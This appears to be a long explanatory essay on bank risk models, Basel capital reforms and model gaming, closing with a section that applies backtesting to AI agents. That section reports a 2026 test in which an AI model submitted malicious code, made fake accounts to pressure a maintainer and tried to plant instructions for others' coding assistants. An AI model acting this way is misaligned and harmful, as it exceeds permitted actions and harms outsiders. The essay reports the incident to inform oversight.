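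UBS had also bought protection from specialist insurers, but it overlooked that the insurers' ability to pay depended on the assets they insured. If CDOs lost value, the insurers that had guaranteed them would owe more and become more likely to fail, just when UBS needed them to pay.

Since the VaR model measured hardly any risk, the positions required hardly any capital. This left the bank short of capital when losses came, and it also made the trade attractive. Super senior securities paid so little interest that a bank needed a huge amount of them to earn much. Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of them and earns 0.2% a year after funding costs, or $100 million. If the trade requires capital of 8%, or $4 billion, the bank earns 2.5% on its capital and has little reason to make the trade. If it requires only $200 million, the return is 50%, which is a strong incentive to buy more.

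UBS's management did little to counteract this. It lent to all its businesses on the same cheap terms, whatever they bought with the money, and set no hard limits on the size of the balance sheet until mid-2007. Most of the businesses also had no limit on the face value of such holdings, so nothing restricted the holdings' growth once they counted as safe under the model.

In early 2008 UBS stopped including its American mortgage positions in its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions". VaR had been just as inadequate for those positions when the bank was buying them.

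Banks elsewhere kept risk outside their models by moving it into separate companies called conduits. A conduit bought long-term assets such as mortgage securities with money borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time, and the bank promised to provide the money if lenders withdrew. The bank still carried much of the risk, but under the 1988 rules it generally needed no capital for a promise to lend for less than a year. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) cites research by the economist Viral Acharya and his co-authors, who found that banks designed guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and did so more if they had little capital. A better internal model would not have closed this gap, because it was in the regulators' own formula.

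### Many banks with similar models

A VaR model treats price changes as if market participants had no effect on them. That is reasonable for one small trader, but large banks move prices when they buy and sell. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call the resulting danger endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to events and to one another.

The capital rules could amplify the effects of understated risk. Suppose a bank has $6 million of capital and must hold capital equal to three times its ten-day VaR. If VaR is 2% of the portfolio, the requirement is 6%, and the bank can hold $100 million of securities. After a calm period, VaR falls to 1%, the requirement falls to 3%, and the bank can borrow to hold $200 million. If prices then drop by 1% and VaR returns to 2%, the bank loses $2 million, and its remaining $4 million of capital supports only $67 million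 of securities. It has to raise capital or sell about two-thirds of its portfolio.

A bank selling alone could probably find buyers. But if twenty banks own similar securities and calculate VaR from similar price histories, their limits tighten at the same time and they all try to sell. Prices fall further, which raises VaR again. Each model may have described its own bank's risk fairly well as long as the other banks weren't selling too.

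There is good evidence that low capital requirements encouraged banks to buy mortgage securities. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) cites Acharya's argument that these requirements attracted so many banks that the securities endangered the whole system. UBS's experience fits this argument. Toward the end of the boom, banks could create new CDOs only as long as firms such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup would keep the super senior slices that other investors didn't want. All three assumed these slices were safe, and when that assumption failed, none of them could sell to the others.

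It is less certain that rising VaR then forced many sales. The VaR figures that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied adjusted slowly in the 1998 crisis, and the capital rule averages VaR over 60 days. Models that react this slowly give poor warning of danger, but they are also unlikely to force a bank to sell within days. UBS failed to reduce its mortgage positions because it found no buyers, and Bear Stearns ran out of cash because lenders left. Shared models may still have contributed, since a trader's own limits can take effect much faster than the capital requirement, but it is hard to measure how much of the selling they caused.

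### Reasons to report a low number

The Swiss commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that its risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. Managers had considered asking for higher limits in 2007, which suggests that they believed their own figures.

Honest error can't be the full explanation, though, if banks' risk estimates are lowest where banks benefit most from low ones. Four studies looked for this pattern. They couldn't observe banks' intentions, so each compares cases where the risk should be the same but the reward for understating it differs.

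In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined trading models using 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should still have exceptions on only one day in a hundred. If exceptions become more frequent when the bank is short of capital, it may be understating its VaR to reduce the capital it must hold.

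When a bank's equity, as a share of its assets, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with that much less equity understated its VaR by roughly 20%. They also found that reported VaR tracked past market volatility less closely when a bank had little capital, which suggests that banks used their discretion over volatility assumptions.

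A slow model could produce the same pattern without any intent to understate risk. A bank with one may have lost money in the first months of the crisis, which reduced its capital, and then had more exceptions because its model was still slow. Begley and colleagues used the backtesting zones to distinguish this from deliberate understatement. A bank with three exceptions over the past three quarters can expect to stay green and has a reason to be careful, while a bank with four can expect to turn yellow anyway and loses less by understating its risk. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.4 in the next quarter, compared with 0.3 for banks with three or fewer. But the higher group has only 24 observations, and since exceptions cluster, a bank with several recent ones would probably have had more in any case. The strongest evidence of deliberate understatement from this test is that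 low capital had a larger effect just above the threshold than just below it.

### Rating the same borrower twice

Credit models offer a cleaner test, because two banks that lend to the same company should estimate the same probability that it will default. Behn and colleagues used German records on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had applied to use internal credit models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under approved models and others still under the standardised approach. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under approved models affected capital requirements.

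| | Loans still under the standardised approach | Loans under approved models |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Average risk weight by the model formula | 59% | 49% |

The loans under approved models looked safer but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. Using actual default rates instead of predicted ones would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76%.

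These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had one loan in each group, from two different banks. For the same company in the same year, the estimate that counted toward capital was 22% to 29% lower than the one that didn't. The gap was wider at banks with less spare capital.

The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made in the year after the new rules began. Banks do not seem to have lowered the estimates for their existing loans, because a company's figure did not change significantly when its loan moved to an approved model. A loan officer often knows unfavourable things about a borrower that the accounts don't show, and once a low estimate saves capital, the bank has less reason to record them. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends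 to lose its value once people are rewarded for it. They say their findings are not about outright fraud.

Approval was a meaningful test, since the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. But they underestimated the overall level of risk, and the capital requirement depends on that level.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan. From 2010 to 2013, fifteen banks reported their own estimates for such loans to the authorities, covering 7,569 borrowers. Some banks' estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and others' were as much as 69% above it.

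Banks with less capital predicted lower default rates. On average, a bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower predicted default rates that were 0.07 percentage points lower. Small differences in these predictions affect how much capital a bank needs. Under the Basel formula, cutting a typical loan's predicted default rate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%, which reduces the capital required for a $100 million loan from $7.2 million to $6 million.

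Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. This makes it less likely that some banks are just more optimistic and hold little capital for that reason. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which would be odd if the banks believed those estimates.

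The study did not compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, so it shows only that some banks' estimates were lower than others'. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also found that nine large American banks disagreed widely about the same loans, but that only a few had default estimates that were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary uncertainty.

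### What happened after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, before and after supervisors approved their credit models. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points from an average of 51.5% of total assets. For the average bank, that would raise the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

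A fall was partly the purpose of the reform, so the study tests four explanations. Banks may have moved into safer loans, measured their risks more accurately, used faulty models in good faith, or manipulated the figures. Several results fit manipulation best:

- The fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain.
- It was smaller in countries with strict external audits, and larger where supervisors had many banks with approved credit models to watch.
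- Weakly capitalised banks did not go on to have more bad loans after approval, as they might have done if their models had misled them too.
- Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand if they still used the fixed formula. It did not rise if they had approved models, and it fell if they also had little capital.

The evidence on supervision is weaker than it looks. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that closer scrutiny would reduce manipulation but not honest mistakes, because supervisors are unlikely to understand a bank's model better than the bank does. But independent reviewers often find honest mistakes, which is why banks employ validators. The test for safer loans is also inconclusive. Few banks published enough detail, and among the few that did, the overall fall was no longer statistically significant. In a summary on VoxEU, the two economists describe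 their work as a first step toward distinguishing accidental from strategic underestimation.

A bank can also lower its reported risk without breaking a rule. In a later study of trading models, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history, and that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A supervisor could approve each choice separately and still end up with a model biased toward low risk figures.

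### What the studies can say about the years before 2008

Most of this evidence is too recent to explain the build-up to the crisis. Plosser and Santos's data begin in 2010. Behn and colleagues' default estimates begin in 2008, although some of the loans date from 2006 and 2007. Mariathasan and Merrouche's data begin in 2004, but the first approvals in their sample came in 2007, when banks had already bought most of the mortgage securities behind their later losses.

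Only Begley and colleagues cover trading models throughout the boom. They found that banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, when correct models would have produced 0.63. Exceptions then rose to about 1.5 a quarter from 2007 to 2009. Before the crisis, banks were overstating their risk of ordinary daily losses, as the American and Canadian studies had also found. The pre-crisis figures don't support the idea that banks routinely understated their VaR during the boom, though banks may still have been dishonest about rarer losses, which daily exceptions can't reveal.

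Banks also had less to gain from saving capital on trading than the later scandals might suggest. In 2008, after VaR had risen, the trading requirement equalled on average 4.1% of the banks' core capital. Understating VaR by a fifth would therefore have saved a typical bank less than 1% of its core capital, and would have been a far smaller error than the missing mortgage risk at UBS.

### How much of the crisis the models explain

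According to the Institute of Economic Affairs, the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for large banks, argued in a paper that internal models cannot have caused the crisis because most banks began using them only in 2008. This is a good defence of credit models, but it doesn't cover trading models, which supervisors had been approving since the late 1990s. UBS held its super senior securities in its trading book.

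Banks without approved credit models also failed. Northern Rock had become fragile under the 1988 formula, well before regulators approved its models. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in September 2008, when the United States still applied that formula to lending. It had bad loans and was losing depositors, and neither problem depended on an internal model. In another version of their study, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that for banks outside the Basel II rules, capital relative to risk-weighted assets and capital relative to total assets predicted failure about equally well. For banks under Basel II, capital relative to total assets was the more reliable predictor when the danger of a crisis was high.

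Even at UBS, the models were only one cause of the losses. CFO summarises the bank's own explanations as an obsession with growth, flawed measures of risk, and its culture. Neither UBS nor its supervisor tried to estimate how much each cause contributed, and the supervisor thought that the combination had caused the losses. Even a capital requirement of the full 8% would not have covered them. UBS would have needed $4 billion of capital for its $50 billion of super senior securities, less than a fifth of what it lost on them.

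But leverage and poor lending were partly connected to the models. Capital requirements limit how much a bank can borrow, so when a model assigns no risk to an asset, the bank can buy more of it with borrowed money. The banks that kept the super senior slices also helped finance new subprime loans, because the CDO business depended on someone holding the slices nobody else wanted. If the charge had been $4 billion, UBS might have held far fewer of them. This is the most convincing case for blaming the models, and it applies much more to the few large banks that traded these securities than to ordinary mortgage lenders.

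The loss of short-term funding is harder to connect to the models. Bear Stearns and Northern Rock failed when their funding disappeared, which neither a VaR model nor a credit model is designed to predict.

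## Limits that do not depend on the bank's own model

After the crisis, regulators wrote separate rules for the loss of funding that had brought down Bear Stearns and Northern Rock. For capital, they kept internal models, but between 2009 and 2017 they added limits that depend less on a bank's own estimates, or not at all. They added each limit in response to a particular fault.

### Stressed VaR

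UBS had calculated its VaR from five years of growth, and a model with only calm data will forecast small losses. In 2009 the Basel Committee therefore added a second figure, stressed VaR. The bank runs today's portfolio through the same model, but with prices from a twelve-month period in which that portfolio would have lost heavily, such as 2008. It then adds the two charges together:

Requirement = (the larger of yesterday's VaR and m × average VaR) + (the larger of the latest stressed VaR and m × average stressed VaR),

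where the averages cover 60 business days and each multiplier m is at least three.

The hypothetical $100 million portfolio had a ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million and a requirement of $22 million. If prices from 2008 give a stressed VaR of $15 million, the requirement rises by $45 million to $67 million. If ordinary VaR then halves in a quiet market, the total falls by only about a sixth, so a bank can no longer double its holdings on the same capital after a calm spell. Adding the two measures counts some risk twice. The newer rules replace both with a single expected shortfall measure, calibrated to a period of stress.

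Stressed VaR still comes from the bank's own model, so using prices from a bad year doesn't capture a risk that the model leaves out. UBS treated its super senior securities as fully hedged, so they might have added little to stressed VaR either.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio doesn't depend on risk estimates. Under Basel III, the rules the Committee first announced in 2010, a bank's core capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, including many promises to lend that don't appear on its balance sheet. A payment limit on an AI agent would similarly apply however well the agent did in tests.

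UBS's $50 billion of super senior securities would have needed $1.5 billion of capital, regardless of its model's results. If the securities earned $100 million a year, the return on that capital would have been 6.7%, compared with 50% on the $200 million in the earlier example. The $1.5 billion would have covered only a small part of the $21.7 billion loss, so the main benefit would have been to make the trade less attractive.

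The leverage ratio has the same weakness that banks exploited in the 1988 formula. It requires the same 3% capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank at the limit has a reason to swap bonds for loans. Regulators therefore apply it alongside the older requirement that core capital be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Leaving aside the extra buffers that banks hold, the leverage ratio is stricter only when risk-weighted assets are less than half of total exposures.

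Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, studied whether the swapping undoes the benefit. In their theoretical model, banks at the limit take more risk, but the extra capital more than offsets it. Their estimates for a large sample of EU banks also suggest that the requirement would make highly leveraged banks significantly less likely to fail.

### Seventeen banks and one portfolio

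A supervisor can't learn from either limit whether a bank's model is any good. One way to test it is to give many banks the same portfolio and compare the results. The Basel Committee did this in 1994 and published two more such exercises in 2013. By then outsiders had little idea what the banks' figures meant. Hay and Thal Larsen point out in *A slight oversight* that at the end of 2011 risk-weighted assets for market risk were 10% of trading assets at BNP Paribas and 80% at UniCredit. Some of the gap came from different holdings, but the banks disclosed too little for investors to tell how much.

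The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the larger exercise, which took place in June 2013. Seventeen banks in nine countries ran their models on 35 invented portfolios, and ten of the banks also ran theirs on seven portfolios of complex credit products. Supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed.

For the portfolio that combined all 35 sets of positions, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. The standard deviation was 26% of the average. Supervisors had set different multipliers for each bank, from 3 to 4.2 for VaR, but these explained little of the variation. When the Committee recalculated the requirements with every multiplier at 3, the lowest and highest figures stayed the same.

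Much of the difference between banks came from diversification, the allowance for risks that offset one another. For the combined portfolio, it reduced the sum of the separate VaR figures by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank. If the separate figures added up to €100, the reported total would therefore range from €13 to €40. The length of the price history also mattered. When the Committee applied the same data period, ten-day scaling method and percentile calculation to all the banks, about a third of the variation disappeared. The rest came from the daily gains and losses that each bank had calculated for the same positions.

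The exercise couldn't show which bank was right, and the Committee did not try to judge. Because the portfolios were invented, the results show only how far banks might differ on their real ones. The Committee also wanted some disagreement to remain, because banks that all model risk in the same way could make markets less stable. But a threefold difference gives a supervisor a reason to visit the banks with the highest and lowest results, and a backtest at a single bank can't reveal that difference.

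For the complex credit products, the rules already set a minimum charge equal to 8% of a risk measure that was meant to be standard. All the banks calculated this measure with a formula that used their own estimates of default and loss, and the results varied more between banks than those of any of the models. The Committee concluded that a minimum charge may not make banks' figures more alike if it also depends on models.

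### The output floor

In December 2017 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee agreed on a floor based on the regulators' own formula. Disagreement over its level had delayed the whole Basel III package for a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. Under the floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standardised approach alone. It must then use the first total or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher, so its models can reduce its requirement by at most 27.5%.

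An invented bank shows how the floor binds:

| Risk-weighted assets | With the bank's models | Standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | €50 billion | €90 billion |
| Trading | €6 billion | €10 billion |
| Total | €56 billion | €100 billion |

The floor is €72.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure instead of €56 billion. At 8%, its capital requirement rises from about €4.5 billion to €5.8 billion.

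If the bank now gives up its trading model, its modelled total rises to €60 billion. That is still below the floor, so the requirement stays at €5.8 billion. The trading model was not reducing the requirement, because the credit model alone gives the full reduction the floor allows.

The floor also weakens the motive for gaming. This bank's requirement no longer depends on its own loan estimates, so it would gain nothing by lowering them further or by making them more accurate. If it lends another €100 million to companies with a standardised risk weight of 100%, it needs €5.8 million more capital whether the borrowers are safe or risky. The 1988 formula had the same fault.

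### The end of models for operational risk

The 2017 reforms also ended internal models for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and ordinary mistakes. Basel II had let banks estimate the annual loss they would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Few banks had more than about a decade of good records, and the largest losses, such as fines for misconduct, were rare and unlike one another. Backtesting was impractical because a correct model should produce only one exception every thousand years.

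The replacement is a formula based on a bank's income and its past losses. For a bank with €2 billion of income as the rules define it, the basic charge is 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, or €270 million. A multiplier then reflects the bank's average annual losses over ten years:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss ÷ basic charge)^0.8).

At this bank, average losses of €18 million give a multiplier of one. If losses are twice as high, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the charge to about €335 million. National regulators may set the multiplier at one for every bank, as the EU has done, in which case higher losses do not raise the charge.

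Regulators made a similar distinction within lending. The final rules no longer allow banks to model how much they would lose when a large company or another bank defaults, because such defaults are too rare to provide much data. Banks can still use models where there are enough past events to check them against.

### The ECB's review

While the Basel Committee narrowed the rules, the ECB re-examined models that national supervisors had approved years earlier. The review began in 2016 and became the ECB's largest supervisory project up to then. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe.

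For loans to households and small firms, 67% of the investigations found at least one severe problem with the estimated chance of default. Of the investigations that examined the estimated loss after a default, 95% found at least one severe problem with it. Some banks had so little relevant data on losses from large borrowers that they had not based their loss estimates on actual losses at all. In trading models, about 60% of investigations found a severe problem with the method for VaR or stressed VaR.

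The models were not as bad as the number of findings suggests. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently, or because nobody had explained the rules clearly. It also concluded that banks could keep using their models.

In its review of banks' internal models, the ECB issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74% of them restricted a model in some way, for instance by requiring a more cautious figure until the bank fixed the model. The ECB expected these restrictions and the model changes it approved during the review to raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need €22 billion more capital to cover that increase. The average bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets would fall by 0.71 percentage points.

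Nearly all of this increase came from lending. *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*, an article in the trade publication *Risk*, puts the increase for market risk at €11 billion. A 12% error is serious but much smaller than the threefold gap between the highest and lowest banks in the 2013 exercise, partly because an average hides the worst cases. The 12% figure is also an uncertain measure of error, since a temporary restriction may be deliberately too cautious.

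All these models had passed an initial approval and been through years of internal validation. The review needed large teams on site. In 2025 the ECB said it saw no need for another for the time being, although it planned more investigations on its own initiative.

### When the regulator's own model fails

A floor based on the regulators' formula helps only if that formula is sound. The United States had already used a regulator's model, rather than the companies' own, to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By mid-2008, these two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans.

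A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and gave it two capital rules to enforce. One was a fixed minimum of 2.5% of assets plus 0.45% of guarantees. The other required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stressful conditions for mortgage credit and interest rates, under a stress test that took OFHEO almost a decade to design. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists, writing in a series published by Fannie Mae, put the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard at "effectively zero".

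Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comfortably met their capital requirement in every quarter until June 2008. In September the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the forecast rate.

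The three economists then re-estimated the model every quarter with newer loans, and in another version added variables such as credit scores, loan documentation and local unemployment. They ran OFHEO's stress test with each:

| Version of the model | When estimated losses passed the 0.45% minimum | Estimated losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
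| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Updating would have given OFHEO three more quarters' warning, which is useful but late. The scenario accounts for more of the delay. OFHEO had taken it from house prices in Texas and neighbouring states after 1984. In it, prices rose slightly for ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, whereas actual prices fell 18% after 2006. With actual prices and the best version of the model, losses would have passed the minimum by the third quarter of 2006. That result relies on hindsight, and Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to predict the worst housing bust on record. They do criticise the scenario's ten quarters of rising prices, because new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

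The test also covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a 2005 test could not have included them.

OFHEO left the model alone partly for legal reasons. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any change required another round of formal rule-making. Publication also let the companies see which risks the model missed, and Frame and colleagues argue that publication turned the test into a compliance exercise. OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress set its budget each year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. In 2005, after OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, an initial budget bill withheld money until OFHEO's director was replaced.

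A bank's model can be biased because the bank gains from a low figure. OFHEO gained nothing from low figures, but it had little incentive to improve its model and much to fear if it tried. A shared model also spreads one mistake to every firm that uses it. The fixed minimum did no better here, since both companies met it until they failed, even though it was stricter than the stress test throughout. A simple rule therefore doesn't protect anyone if the number in it is too low.

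### Simple rules or precise ones

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a well-known speech given at the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, argues that regulators facing an uncertain financial system should use a few simple, robust rules. The two Bank of England economists draw an analogy with a dog, which catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, without solving equations of motion.

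A bank's risk model can have too many parameters to estimate reliably from the available data. The Basel rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616, and the number of calculations a large bank makes under them grew from single figures to several million. A VaR model that uses the correlations among 3,000 prices, for example, needs 3,000 × 3,001 ÷ 2, or about 4.5 million, variances and covariances, but five years of daily data on those prices contain only about 3.75 million observations. A model with that many parameters will fit the past closely but may forecast badly, because it fits chance patterns as if they would last.

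In a sample of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed a rescue. The risk-weighted capital ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result was reversed, with the risk-weighted ratio predicting failure while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to measure. Their other explanation, which would weaken the case for simplicity, is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, and this may have pushed them toward riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio predicted failure well among the large global banks partly because many of them had no such limit to work around,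 and it may predict less well now that they do.

Later work mostly supports the original findings. Yang examined 417 bank failures from 2008 to 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. Aikman and colleagues found in simulations that simple methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were scarce and large losses were more common than a bell curve implies, as in banking crises.

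Critics in the audience accepted much of Haldane's diagnosis. The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012) records Erkki Liikanen, then head of Finland's central bank, asking whether simple limits would replace risk weights or be added to them. If added, he said, the result "is not simple—but it can make sense". Adam Posen objected that Haldane wanted fewer rules but more discretion for supervisors, when the point of simple rules is to constrain supervisors. Patrick Honohan, Ireland's central bank governor, worried, by contrast, that detailed formal rules make it hard for a supervisor to demand anything beyond them, as the SEC's staff had found with Bear Stearns. Haldane conceded that he didn't know exactly what simpler rules would look like.

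The best technical reply, *The Dog and the Boomerang* (Noss and Murphy, 2017), came from inside the Bank of England. It describes a rule that charged banks a fixed percentage of the face value of their derivatives. The rule made well-hedged portfolios look very risky because it added together positions that mostly cancel out. The charges were so large that they might have discouraged banks from trading through clearing houses, which regulators wanted them to use.

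Simple rules can also understate risk. Suppose a bank gains $10 million for every percentage point that two-year interest rates rise, and loses $10 million for every point that three-year rates rise. A rule that treats all interest rates as one would show no risk. But if two-year rates rise by half a point and three-year rates by a full point, the bank loses $5 million. A rule must treat at least two rates separately to measure this risk. Noss and Murphy prefer a middle course, such as the replacement rule, which sorts interest-rate risk into three maturity bands and allows only some offsetting between them.

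Their example concerns how to measure one portfolio, while Haldane and Madouros were mainly asking which figure predicts that a whole bank will fail, so both can be right. A trading desk needs detail to manage its hedges, and a supervisor still needs a limit that holds when the detail is wrong. The rules agreed in 2017 are long and combine detail with such a limit.

### Why banks are giving up their models

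Basel II rewarded banks for adopting models, but later rules have removed much of that reward. By October 2025, the output floor and the new operational-risk rules were in force in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions represented on the Basel Committee, though not in the United States or Britain.

In the EU the floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. The invented bank has modelled assets of €56 billion, so this year's floor of €55 billion would not affect it, but the 2027 floor of €60 billion would. Britain scheduled its version for January 2027 and the new rules for internal trading models for a year later.

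American law has restricted internal credit models more tightly, and for longer. Since the financial crisis, the largest banks have had to meet the standardised requirement even when their models produce a lower figure, which amounts to a floor of 100%. Trading is different because the American standardised requirement uses banks' own VaR models. In July 2023 regulators proposed abolishing internal models for credit and operational risk but keeping them for trading. Banks opposed the plan, and regulators had still not issued a final rule at the start of 2026.

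Trading models have the weakest prospects. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, another article in Risk, describes large banks considering dropping them, because a credit model can use up the entire capital reduction that the floor allows. A bank that keeps its trading model must also pay for desk-by-desk tests and hold separate capital for inputs it is not allowed to model.

According to the ECB, European banks reduced the number of rating systems for their smaller lending portfolios by about 30% between 2022 and 2024, and cut the amount of additional lending they planned to bring under models by about a quarter. Some banks are also moving business loans to a simpler method, in which the bank estimates only the chance of default and the regulator supplies the other figures.

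A bank that gives up an approved model may well keep using it to price and hedge, but the supervisor then has less reason to examine the model. As more banks rely on the same formula, more of them have a reason to buy the assets it treats too leniently.

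## Counting the failures of an autonomous AI system

Regulators gave up internal models for operational risk because nobody could backtest a loss expected once in a thousand years. The damage an unattended AI agent can do, such as paying a fraudster or deleting a client's files, is mostly operational loss too. But an agent may finish more tasks in a day than a trading model makes forecasts in a year. A supervisor could count the agent's small, frequent errors much as bank supervisors count trading exceptions, but its worst errors may be too rare to show up in the count.

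### Forecast, outcome, exception and period

Each part of a bank's backtest has a possible counterpart:

| Part | Bank trading model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days | A failure rate that the developer states in advance |
| Outcome | The day's profit or loss | What the agent did, according to its log and the systems it touched |
| Exception | A loss larger than the VaR | An event that the approval said should occur no more often than the stated rate |
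| Period | About 250 trading days | A fixed number of tasks |

The period has to be measured in tasks, because one agent may handle ten a day and another ten thousand. The developer also has to fix the number of tasks beforehand, or it could stop counting whenever the record looked good.

An agent's stated failure rate is a cruder forecast than a bank's VaR, which changes every evening with the bank's positions, because the stated rate stays the same whatever work the agent gets. Suppose the invoice agent from the first section fails on 0.5 of every 1,000 invoices from known suppliers and on 10 of every 1,000 from new ones. If 5% of its invoices come from new suppliers, it fails about once in 1,000 tasks. If that share grows to 20%, it fails 2.4 times in 1,000, even with no change to the software. A developer can account for such shifts by stating a separate rate for each kind of task.

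### What counts as an exception

A bank can tell from its accounts whether a loss exceeded its VaR, but someone has to define what counts as a failure for an AI agent. A real case shows how much the failure count depends on that definition.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well seven AI models could attack computer networks. In each run, a model had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people. It submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected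 the code.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) together allow several counts of the same events:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases of real-world harm that AISI could identify | 0 |
| Main lines of activity | 1, plus a handful of related actions |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
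| Runs with an unsanctioned action, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Separate unsanctioned actions | 19, of which 17 by Mythos 5 |

Counting only broken instructions might have given zero as well, because AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. So a definition that lists forbidden acts will miss whatever its author failed to imagine. It is safer to list what the agent may do and count everything else. For the invoice agent, a task would count as an exception if the agent did any of the following:

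- changed or deleted a file or record that the approval does not name
- paid the wrong party or the wrong amount, even if the company later got the money back
- contacted anyone outside the list of suppliers and staff, or told anyone something false

One task counts once, however many wrong actions it contains, because the forecast is a rate per task.

The definition of a failure also needs two grades of severity, each with its own forecast. Bank backtests ignore the size of a loss, and a count of an agent's failures would have the same flaw if it treated a mistyped amount and an unrecoverable payment as equal. A workable dividing line is whether the company can restore the earlier state within a day at small cost. It can do this for a record with a backup, but not after sending money to a fraudster or emailing confidential information.

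### The rule of three

Suppose tasks are independent and each one fails with probability p. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

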